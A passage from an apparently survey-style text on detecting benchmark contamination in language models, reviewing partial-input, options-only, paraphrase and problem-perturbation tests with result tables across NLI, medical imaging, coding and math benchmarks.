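The most direct test used 368 new items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia articles and current-events pages written after 1 September 2026, and dropped any that shared a 13-word sequence with OLMo 2's pre-training data. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which were not among the models tested, then wrote most of the hypotheses, in two styles. For the MNLI style, they followed MNLI's original instructions and saw examples from its training set. For the cue-free style, their instructions prohibited the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

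Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without knowing the intended answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept an item only if every label it received matched the intended one and nobody had flagged a problem. This left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 cue-free items and 52 sentence pairs from earlier and later versions of the same Wikipedia article. The table shows percentage retention for the first two groups.

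| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
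| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

Without nouns, all eight models retained more accuracy on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested retained more on the cue-free items. Among the MNLI-style items, even the hosted models lost less accuracy on those that the hypothesis-only classifier could solve, an effect they had not shown on MNLI itself.

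Memorisation of the items cannot explain any of these results. Every model also retained between 4 and 16 points more on the unseen MNLI-style items than on MNLI. High retention on MNLI can therefore occur without memorisation, and a test that treated it as proof of contamination would also flag items written after the models were trained.

The comparison somewhat favours the new items, however. Their cues are stronger than MNLI's, since the hypothesis-only classifier labelled 65.5% of them correctly, compared with 54.3% of MNLI. They are also easier, as the models scored at least 98% on the intact versions. These differences could hide some memorisation of MNLI.

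The table also shows that the known cues explain only part of the retention. Removing them lowered retention by 4 to 25 points, but the models still retained 37% to 57%. For the seven models that answered directly, this was well above the 14% to 29% they retained on ANLI. Some of what they retained may come from legitimate clues in the remaining words, and some from cues that the instructions did not rule out.

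Text written by language models can contain hidden cues. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, had three models write new hypotheses for part of SNLI. BERT classifiers given only these hypotheses labelled 86% to 96% of them correctly, compared with 72% for hypotheses written by people. GPT-4, for instance, used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. A classifier trained on MNLI would not have learned that such a phrase predicts the label, so its score of 41.9% on the cue-free items is weak evidence that they contain no cues.

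The labels are also weak because most items had a single annotator, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the median time per item was 21 seconds. Keeping only items where the volunteer agreed with the intended label favours easy ones. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. These problems make the individual percentages uncertain, but they don't obviously explain why the order reverses when function words are removed.

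### Whether models use the cues on intact items

A model that relies on a cue when the nouns are missing may still use both sentences when they are intact. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with SNLI items that were likely to contain cues. They kept the hypothesis and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. She is in a green field in the original premise and in the Sahara in the edited one.

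A RoBERTa classifier trained on complete pairs gave the new label at least 76% of the time for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% of the time when a neutral pair had become an entailment. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and reports that models sometimes rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and the data.

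The new items from 2026 support the more favourable view of the large models. All eight scored between 93% and 98% on intact cue-free items, so they could evidently draw these inferences without the familiar cues, even if they used such cues when the nouns were removed.

### Answers from background knowledge

A model may also get an item right because it has already learned that the hypothesis is true. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, gave three models, all now old, premises that did not support the hypothesis. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not imply "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The models were about twice as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when they also labelled the hypothesis true without a premise. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes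 this bias, which comes from facts learned in pre-training, from cues that annotators leave in a dataset.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for the same effect by damaging or deleting only the evidence passages for 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark. Most models then answered "yes" by default, so they measured AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a random question whose answer is yes than to a random question whose answer is no. Guessing at random gives an AUC of 0.5.

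Without the evidence passages, five models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC on BioASQ, compared with 26% to 51% on MNLI without the premise. The wording of the questions is unlikely to explain this, because a classifier given only the questions did no better on the recent test sets than always giving the most common answer. Deleting function words from the passages also reduced performance only slightly. With only nouns and verbs left, the models retained 83% to 96% on BioASQ but 38% to 47% on MNLI.

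Much of that 83% to 96% comes from the intact question, which most of the models could already answer without any passage. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore also measured how much of the passages' contribution survived. For four of the five models, 51% to 73% of it did, compared with at most 25% for the premises in MNLI. For GPT-4o, the passages had added too little to give a clear result.

Biomedical knowledge is the most likely explanation, but the models could also have memorised BioASQ. There were too few yes/no questions per year to test for memorisation by date, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used BioASQ's factoid questions, which ask for a specific fact such as a name. Compared with their scores when given the evidence, the models did about as well without it on questions newer than their training data as on older ones. This fits biomedical knowledge better than memorisation.

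## Withholding the image, the question or the code

Models could answer many BioASQ questions without the evidence passages because the questions were complete without them. A model's diagnosis from an X-ray it never received is harder to explain.

### Medical questions without their pictures

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images. When the images were removed, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. These scores are weak evidence about memorisation, because a case description may contain enough detail for a diagnosis.

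Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The text of such a question may be little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Chance accuracy is 20%. The last column of the table shows retention, calculated from the two scores.

| Model | With image | Without image | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 36% |
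| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | below zero |

On 175 questions, random guessing would nearly always score between 14% and 26%, so four of the models had some information about the answers.

GPT-4o's 3.4% amounts to six correct answers, whereas guessing on every question would have produced about 35. Ignorance alone cannot explain a score that far below chance. GPT-4o often refused to answer when the image was missing, and Gu and colleagues counted refusals as wrong. If it attempted 30 questions, for example, six correct answers would be exactly the number expected from guessing.

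Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. On the full set of NEJM questions, GPT-4o lost 29.6 points without the images, about twice as much as any other model. Part of that drop probably came from refusals, so it may not mean that GPT-4o relies on the images more than the other models do.

To find out what the other models were using, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's accuracy without images fell steadily as they replaced more options, reaching 20.0% when they replaced all four. With images, its accuracy rose to 90.9%, because irrelevant options are easy to reject when the image is there.

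This result fits both memorisation and shortcuts. If the text is only "What is the diagnosis?", it cannot identify the question, so the original options may be the only possible trigger for a stored answer. Replacing them removes that trigger, but it also removes any shortcut based on how the options relate to each other. For instance, exam writers often choose wrong options that resemble the right one, so the option that has most in common with the rest can be a good guess.

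Models can still use both routes when the original options are reordered. With the new order, GPT-5 lost ten correct answers out of 66 and o4-mini lost none, so the position of the answer explains little of their success.

### Images that do not exist

Unlike GPT-4o, many models answer as if they had received the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

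Asadi and colleagues removed the images or video from six benchmarks, and four models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average. That figure doesn't subtract chance accuracy, so it is higher than retention would be. On yes/no questions, for example, a model that scores 75% with images could keep two-thirds of its accuracy by guessing. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without. It kept 67% of its accuracy, but its retention is 52%.

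The models got these scores without being told that anything was missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five.

The added instruction removed no information about the answer, so the model must have used the same information differently. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the wording when it is told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it assumes an image exists. Inventing an image may work like restoring a missing question, with the model inferring what the picture most likely shows and then answering from that.

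The result could also have more ordinary explanations, since the new instruction asked for a written reason and conflicted with the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to use the image. Asadi and colleagues made this comparison with only one model. Still, benchmark developers often look for questions that don't need the image by asking models to guess, and this result suggests they will miss some.

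Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MedXpertQA-MM and on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, when the prompt named the benchmark. A benchmark's name contains no medical information, so the model had probably learned something about these benchmarks in training, perhaps particular answers or the habits of the people who wrote the questions.

### A text-only model in first place

Such habits can be enough for a very high score. ReXVQA is a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small, text-only version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 questions from its public training set, with the images removed. This model ranked first on the benchmark's private test questions, ahead of every leading model that was given the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

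The small model could hardly have memorised the test answers, because Alibaba released the original model about nine months before the benchmark appeared and the test questions were not public. It must have learned which answers tend to go with which questions, much as the hypothesis-only classifiers did with SNLI. A model can therefore score highly without images on a benchmark whose test items it has never seen. The result does not show that the leading models use the same cues, since Asadi and colleagues trained only the small model to find them.

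Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without the image. With three models, this left 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA. They call the removed questions compromised, but luck would account for many of them. If three models guessed independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right on about 49% of them.

The filter also makes the remaining questions unusually hard for the models that took part in it. On those 240 questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is below chance. The filter had removed every question GPT-5.1 answered correctly without the image. If it often gave the same answer after seeing the image, it would do worse than random guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part.

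### Test-taking skill or memory

Researchers who find high scores without images disagree about the cause. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) attributes these scores to ordinary test-taking skill. Its benchmark has 2,548 Vietnamese questions from school-leaving exams, driving tests and IQ tests. Five commercial models averaged 72.7% with the images and 51.47% without them, compared with 25.92% for chance.

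Some questions did not need the image, but only 185 of them. Even if the models got all of those right, they must have averaged about 48% on the rest. Dang and colleagues sorted the answers of two models by the explanation that each model gave:

| Explanation for the answer | Claude Sonnet 4: share of answers | Claude Sonnet 4: accuracy | Gemini 3 Pro: share of answers | Gemini 3 Pro: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
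| Subject knowledge or ruling out options | 63.1% | 52.3% | 77.8% | 67.7% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 36.3% | 4.7% | 25.2% |
| Remembering the question | 0% | – | 9.9% | 54.2% |
| Image not needed | 7.3% | 77.8% | 7.3% | 94.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro claimed to remember 253 questions. Dang and colleagues could confirm only 56 of these claims against the original exams, and the model did worse on the questions it claimed to remember than on those it reasoned about. So a model's claim to remember a question is poor evidence that it will answer it correctly.

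But the absence of such a claim is poor evidence too, because a model can recall an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. The second row of the table suggests that these explanations are incomplete. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to guess on about 740 questions, yet its accuracy on them was ten points above chance, too large a margin to be luck. It might have been using recalled answers or cues in the options, but its explanations don't show which.

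Dang and colleagues also report that removing the 56 confirmed questions changed average accuracy by only 0.06 points, but they calculated this from scores with the images present. The effect on scores without images would also be small. Even if Gemini 3 Pro got all 56 right without the images, leaving them out would lower its score of 64.0% by less than a point. Confirmed recall therefore explains very little of the scores without images, but the exams are public, and the models may have memorised answers without any sign of it in their responses.

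Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) are more suspicious of success without images. To build the benchmark *MMReason*, they turned multiple-choice questions into open ones and added new questions. They then withheld the images and discarded every question that at least one of several models answered correctly. This left 1,384 of the 2,941 questions. Lucky guesses are much rarer on open questions, so this filter has less of the problem that affected MicroVQA.

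Yao and colleagues describe the discarded questions as either possibly memorised or only weakly dependent on the image. Both kinds are bad tests of vision, so a benchmark developer can discard them without knowing which is which. Detecting contamination requires separating the two, which the filter cannot do.

They also describe a model that produced the correct option letter after they had deleted the options, which they consider clear memorisation. Nothing in the remaining text indicates which letter is correct, so text recovery and background knowledge can't explain the answer. But with four options, a model that writes a letter out of habit will be right a quarter of the time, so one example proves little. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested this over whole benchmarks in 2024 and found almost no sign that models remembered the letters.

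### A benchmark that passes

Some benchmarks become nearly impossible when the essential part is missing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions about images and video clips, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Models answer in free text, and a second model checks each answer against a list of required facts. People scored 93.1%. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them.

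Guo and colleagues ran the test without media three times. GPT-6 Astra solved 67 tasks at least once, but only four on all three attempts. A model that has stored an answer or relies on a strong shortcut should usually give the same answer each time, while guesses vary more. Many of the successes were on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it. The wording of a few questions revealed the answer. When asked what had created the "muddy channel" that rescue workers were clearing, for example, the model reasonably suggested a flash flood.

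Models are unlikely to score highly on the benchmark without the images and videos, because they have no answer options to compare and the questions are new, although some of the media may be in the training data. Reviewers also rejected about 85% of the questions annotators first wrote.

The prompt probably helped keep the score low, though. In the test without media, it told the model not to guess and to admit when it lacked the information to answer, so the 6.6% depends partly on how well GPT-6 Astra followed this instruction. If 150 of the tasks had two possible answers, a model that guessed on all of them would get about 75 right, or 14% of the benchmark.

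This also means the 6.6% is not comparable with the 43.9% that GPT-5.1 scored on MedXpertQA-MM, where the prompt required the model to choose an option. An experimenter could run both prompts on the same questions and report the share of refusals under each. If accuracy stayed near chance even when the model had to answer, the benchmark would pass a much stricter test.

### Seeing only the options

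Options-only tests withhold the question and show the model only the answer options. In 2025 experiments, Balepur and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the ARC science questions correctly this way. They then read 180 explanations that three models had written for their options-only answers. The models ruled out false options, guessed the missing question, relied on superficial cues, recalled facts about single options and noticed patterns among the options. Of these strategies, only relying on superficial cues was associated with wrong answers.

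Balepur and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro four answer options without the question: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The withheld question was which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat. The model chose the correct answer, the car engine, but its reason was that the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

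Researchers checked whether models' explanations of their answers were informative. GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from that model's explanation more than 90% of the time, and the explanations mentioned cues that the researchers had planted. These results make the explanations more credible, but an explanation can be consistent with an answer and still leave out that the model had seen the question before.

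Writing out the reasoning improved options-only accuracy in just 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and longer reasoning helped only slightly. Much of the information the models used must therefore have been available without written steps. Memory or shortcuts would explain this, but a model may also be able to infer a simple question without writing anything down.

In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) conclude that contamination is the main cause of options-only success. They tested 17 open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Qwen2-72B scored 48.8% from the options alone. Shuffling the options barely changed the models' scores, but replacing the wrong options with wrong options from other questions reduced Qwen2-72B's score to 35.3%. Cao and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised particular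 sets of options.

As with the medical questions, a model that had memorised nothing would also fail if the options were replaced. Without the refrigerator and the frying pan, the car engine no longer stands out, so a model can no longer infer anything about the question from the options.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They chose 30 subjects from a benchmark, trained a model on the test questions from 15, and kept the other 15 as a control. The table shows accuracy when the model sees only the answer options. CMMLU is a Chinese benchmark similar to MMLU.

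| Model and benchmark | Subjects | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | Trained | 30.8% | 63.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | Control | 27.7% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CMMLU | Trained | 33.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, CMMLU | Control | 32.0% | 34.4% |

If the models had learned only general patterns in the benchmark, their scores should have risen by similar amounts on both groups of subjects. Scores rose far more on the subjects used in training, so most of the gain came from exposure to the particular questions. The smaller gains on the control subjects suggest that the models also learned some general patterns.

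This shows that contamination can produce high options-only scores, but not that it produced the 48.8% scored by Qwen2-72B, whose training data are unknown. Balepur and colleagues' results show that models can succeed by legitimate reasoning, but cannot rule out that the questions had leaked. The two sets of findings are compatible because a model may recall the answer to one question and work out the answer to another from its options, and both count as successes in the score.

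Unseen questions in the same style would help to separate the effect of prior exposure from that of reasoning or shortcuts. Suppose a model that sees only the answer options scores 49% on an old benchmark and 40% on new questions of equal difficulty, with chance at 25%. Exposure would then explain about nine of the 24 points above chance, and reasoning or shortcuts would explain the other 15.

Cao and colleagues propose detecting contamination question by question. They shuffle the options four times and flag a question if the model picks the right answer at least twice without seeing the question. With four options, a model that guesses at random would have 26% of clean questions flagged.

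In their test of the method, 76% of the flagged questions were contaminated, and the method found 85% of all contaminated questions. But every contaminated question came from HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday situations, and every clean one came from MMLU. The model might have learned to recognise typical HellaSwag answers, in which case the method would also flag HellaSwag questions that were not in the model's training data. A fair test would need clean questions from HellaSwag too.

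Cao and colleagues left out models trained for conversation, because such models may learn to reject a prompt that contains no question. A conversational model that had memorised a benchmark could therefore refuse to answer and get a low options-only score.

### Fixing code without the code

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Each task consists of an issue, which is a user's report of a problem, and the project's code repository. The model must change the code so that a set of tests passes. Without the repository, a model should often be unable to tell even which file to edit.

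In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the issue description and asked them to name the file that needed fixing. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with at most 53% on tasks from repositories outside the benchmark.

The 53% shows that models can often name the file without having memorised the benchmark. An issue may quote an error message that contains the file name, or mention a function whose location is easy to guess. The 23-point gap is consistent with models having memorised some of the tasks, but the benchmark uses well-known projects, and a model that has read a project's code may know how its files are organised, as an experienced developer would. New issues from the same projects would be a better control, because this general knowledge should help about equally with old and new issues.

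Some issues also contain the solution. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) describes an issue from SymPy, a mathematics library, that included the exact code needed for the fix. A model could copy this code without remembering anything, so hiding the repository does not always remove the answer.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more detailed test on SWE-bench Verified. Human experts divided each issue into pieces of information, ordered from broad to specific. The model first received the task's identifier and a few pieces, then more in each round, but never the repository, the recorded fix or the tests. The researchers checked whether it could produce the names of the affected files or functions, the logic of the repair, or lines from the fix and details of the tests.

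These outcomes differ in how strongly they suggest memorisation. A model can guess a file name, and a good programmer might work out the logic of a repair from a detailed issue. Specific details of tests the model was not given are much harder to infer. An early success is also stronger evidence, because the model has had less text from which to work out the answer.

OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer reliably measures coding ability at the frontier. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The faulty tests make the contamination more serious. If a test accepts only something close to the original fix, a model that remembers that fix will pass, but one that solves the problem in its own way may fail.

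## Rewritten problems and the opposite prediction

If someone changed a bug in SWE-bench so that it needed a different fix, a model that had memorised the old fix would fail, while a model that can repair code should still succeed. Tests that rewrite problems therefore treat a fall in accuracy as the sign of memorisation, whereas tests that degrade the input look for a steady score. These opposite predictions are consistent because degradation removes what a model needs to work out the answer, while rewriting changes the problem so that it no longer matches whatever the model may have stored.

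### What each change should do

The table applies this to a problem like the one about James's letters, where the recorded answer is 624. Each row describes a model that relies on only one thing, except that the first model can also solve a question when given the full text.

| What the model relies on | Noise that hides the numbers | Paraphrase | Changed numbers | Changed problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
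| Memory of the wording | Right, if it restores the question | Right | Right, unless it restores the old numbers | Right, unless it restores the old problem |
| Memory of the answer | Right, if what remains triggers the answer | Right, if the new words trigger the answer | Wrong, gives the old answer | Wrong, gives the old answer |
| Memory of the method | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong, applies the old method |
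| Real solving | Wrong | Right | Right | Right, if the new problem is no harder |

Paraphrasing is the weakest of these tests because it catches only a model whose stored answer depends on the exact wording. Changing the numbers is much better at catching stored answers, and the wrong answer helps show why the model failed. Suppose the original answer was 624 and the new numbers make it 1,248. A model that answers 624 is probably recalling the old answer, while one that answers 1,284 has probably made a slip. Only changing the problem itself, rather than its wording or numbers, catches a memorised method, but a good solver may also fail if the new problem is harder.

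The first column applies to noise heavy enough to remove information, but lighter noise can also lower accuracy. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added typing errors to several benchmarks at a rate of 0.1. GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points on average with its thinking mode on, and GSM8K was the most vulnerable task across the leading models. A model reciting GSM8K's answers should have lost little there, so the result fits solving better than recitation, unless the errors also stopped the model from recognising the questions.

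### Changing only the words

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tested six models on 100 MMLU questions. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each question. The paraphrase used different words, and the indirect version also replaced names with descriptions. For example, "George Washington" might become "the first US president". Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the paraphrases and 7.0 points on the indirect versions.

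| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |

The paper attributes the losses to familiarity with the original wording, but the table suggests other causes. GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on the paraphrases, perhaps because it had written them and its own phrasing was easier for it. The indirect versions may be harder even for a model that has never seen MMLU, because it must also work out who or what the description refers to.

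DeepSeek-R1 scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem in how the experiment collected its answers. A score that low had little room to fall when the questions were rewritten. Yet the paper attributes the steady score to a different kind of memorisation, in which the model stores the concepts behind the questions instead of the words. If a fall shows memorised wording and a steady score shows memorised concepts, no result could show that a model hasn't memorised the material.

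The paper also reports losses of 19.8 points in both law and ethics, and links them to high contamination in those areas. But the contamination rates it cites come from related subjects such as accounting and philosophy, each with only nine questions. The losses by subject average 11.5 points, which doesn't match the 7.0 points in the main result.

Paraphrases can also lose information. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had two 7-billion-parameter models answer reworded science questions from ARC. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points, but some of the paraphrases added or left out information despite automatic checks. Suppose one paraphrase in ten loses something essential, and a model that normally scores 90% can only guess among four options on those questions. Its accuracy would fall 6.5 points, to 83.5%, even if it had memorised nothing.

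In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked their paraphrases more strictly. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of the pairs they examined asked exactly the same thing. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, but many individual answers flipped. Some went from wrong to right, which memory of the original wording cannot explain.

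On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the original questions and 89.7% on average across all the wordings. When Faghih and colleagues took the most common result for each question, the score was 93.6%. If GPT-4.1 had needed the original wording to recall its answers, it should have failed most paraphrases of the same question, but its errors look more like occasional slips.

Small losses can also be luck, especially when an experiment covers many models. In *MATHCONSTRUCT*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) collected 121 competition problems that ask for a mathematical object, such as a matrix with certain properties. They tested 12 models on the original problems and on versions that GPT-4o had reworded. Only o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI, stood out, with a gap of 4.0 ± 3.6 points.

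That interval spans two standard errors in each direction, so the gap would be significant if o1-mini were the only model tested, with a p-value of about 0.03. But if none of 12 models were contaminated, at least one would still show a gap this large in either direction about a quarter of the time. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.004. The o1-mini result is not significant at that threshold.

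### Equivalents in the training data

A steady score after paraphrasing doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated, because it may have trained on other versions of the same question. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training text a semantic duplicate if learning to solve the problem in it is enough to solve the test item, however different the two look. For example, one task in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. They found a training text that describes the same task in different words and contains a different program that solves it.

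In the revised version of their paper, they found semantic duplicates for every MBPP problem and for 76% of CodeForces problems, down from 78% in the first version. No single filtering method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the methods together removed 10.9% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

These duplicates can raise scores even when they make up a small part of the training data. When duplicates were included at a rate meant to match real training data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on MuSR mysteries that had no duplicates in the training set. The first version of this experiment gave mixed results on these mysteries, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Training on texts that resembled MuSR but were not duplicates barely changed accuracy, which suggests that a similar topic or style is not enough to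 raise scores.

Suppose the training data contained the problem about James's letters in a dozen wordings, all with the answer 624. A model could learn to associate 624 with three pages, two friends and twice a week, whatever the other words are. It would then also pass when an experimenter paraphrased the problem. *LogitTrace* (2025) calls this implicit contamination, meaning contamination whose effects persist after rephrasing or translation.

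Changing the numbers would expose a model that relies on a stored 624, but not one that learned the method from those dozen versions, since the method still gives the right answer. A model may also have stored the answer without using it. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Magar and Schwartz in which models memorised test items but did not always exploit them. Passing a changed-number test therefore shows that a model doesn't need a stored answer, but doesn't rule out that it has one.

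### Changing the problem

Huang and colleagues built MATH-Perturb, published in February 2025, to detect memorised methods as well as memorised answers. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and wrote two variants of each with new answers: a simple one that keeps the solution method and a hard one that the original method no longer solves. The table shows results for four of the 18 models they tested.

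| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The paper's abstract reports that o1-mini scored 16.49 points lower on the hard variants than on the simple ones. TheSCORE_GAP from the original problems to the hard variants is 15.78 points. Since o1-mini did just as well on the simple variants as on the originals, it was not reciting old answers. It may have relied on memorised methods, but the hard variants are also more difficult than the originals. Some have polynomials of higher degree, or numbers so large that trying every case no longer works.

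To separate these causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorisation. With a sample this small, the true share for o1-mini could easily be anywhere between 20% and 60%. The rest of o1-mini's errors were ordinary failures on difficult problems.

Even the errors blamed on memorisation rarely involved a stored answer. For all but three models, the original problem's answer accounted for less than 10% of the errors on hard variants. In one problem, the original asks for all whole numbers that satisfy an equation, and there is only one, 5. The hard variant changes the equation and asks for the smallest solution. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation but answered the old request, giving two solutions, 10 and 13, instead of just 10. It answered correctly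 in the other 15.

A model can also pick up an unsuitable method from its prompt. When Huang and colleagues showed models the original problem and its solution as an example, the large commercial models solved many hard variants they had failed before, but also failed many they had solved. For most models, the net gain was under five points. So models may misapply a method because they tend to follow familiar patterns, whether from the training data or the prompt.

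The clearest evidence of stored answers comes from an older model, MetaMath-13B, and its results on the simple variants. MATH has a training set, which developers are free to use, and a test set. MetaMath solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 5.2% of the original test problems. On the simple variants, it solved 7.3% of the training problems and 7.8% of the test problems. Its 27-point advantage on the training problems disappeared when the details changed, so most of it must have come from memory of those particular problems.

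Even changing a number can alter the difficulty. One problem in MathConstruct is to find an n × n matrix of rank at most 3, with zeros on the diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else. When n is 2, every matrix meets the rank condition, so the problem is trivial. Balunović and colleagues varied the size of ten problems and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved nearly all the tiny versions and did steadily worse as the solutions became longer. They kept such extreme versions out of the benchmark.

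### Altered images with new answers

A model known to be uncontaminated can show whether the rewritten questions are harder. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, applied this control to models that answer questions about images. They kept each question but changed its image. In one example, a speed-limit sign changes from 35 to 45, which changes the correct option, while the rest of the road looks much the same. They made the new images with an image generator and removed any for which the question had no clear answer.

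They then trained two open models on the original test questions and compared them with untouched copies. The table gives results on MMStar, a benchmark of questions that require the image. The ranges cover different training methods and one to three passes through the test questions.

| Model | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, contaminated | 41.8–54.3% | 33.3–44.2% |
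| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, contaminated | 78.4–99.0% | 55.0–71.3% |

The clean models improved on the altered questions, so those questions were easier, partly because the generator often made the important detail more visible. Every contaminated model got worse on them. Greater difficulty cannot explain that decline, so it is much stronger evidence of memorisation than a fall on MATH-Perturb's hard variants.

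The method also detected models trained on paraphrased questions. LLaVA models trained on reworded versions of RealWorldQA, another image benchmark, lost between 2.7 and 20.2 points on the altered images, while the clean model gained 4.3. The reworded questions still paired each image with its original answer, and the altered images changed that pairing.

Park and colleagues treat any fall in accuracy as a sign of contamination, so that the test doesn't need a clean model for comparison. But this rule can fail when the altered questions differ in difficulty from the originals. If a clean model would score 30 points higher on the altered questions, a lightly contaminated model could still improve and escape detection. Harder questions could cause a clean model to fail the test. A contaminated model may also answer correctly when an altered image looks too different from the original to trigger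 its memory. Park and colleagues found that 8 of the 440 altered RealWorldQA images differed this much.

### Puzzles in disguised languages

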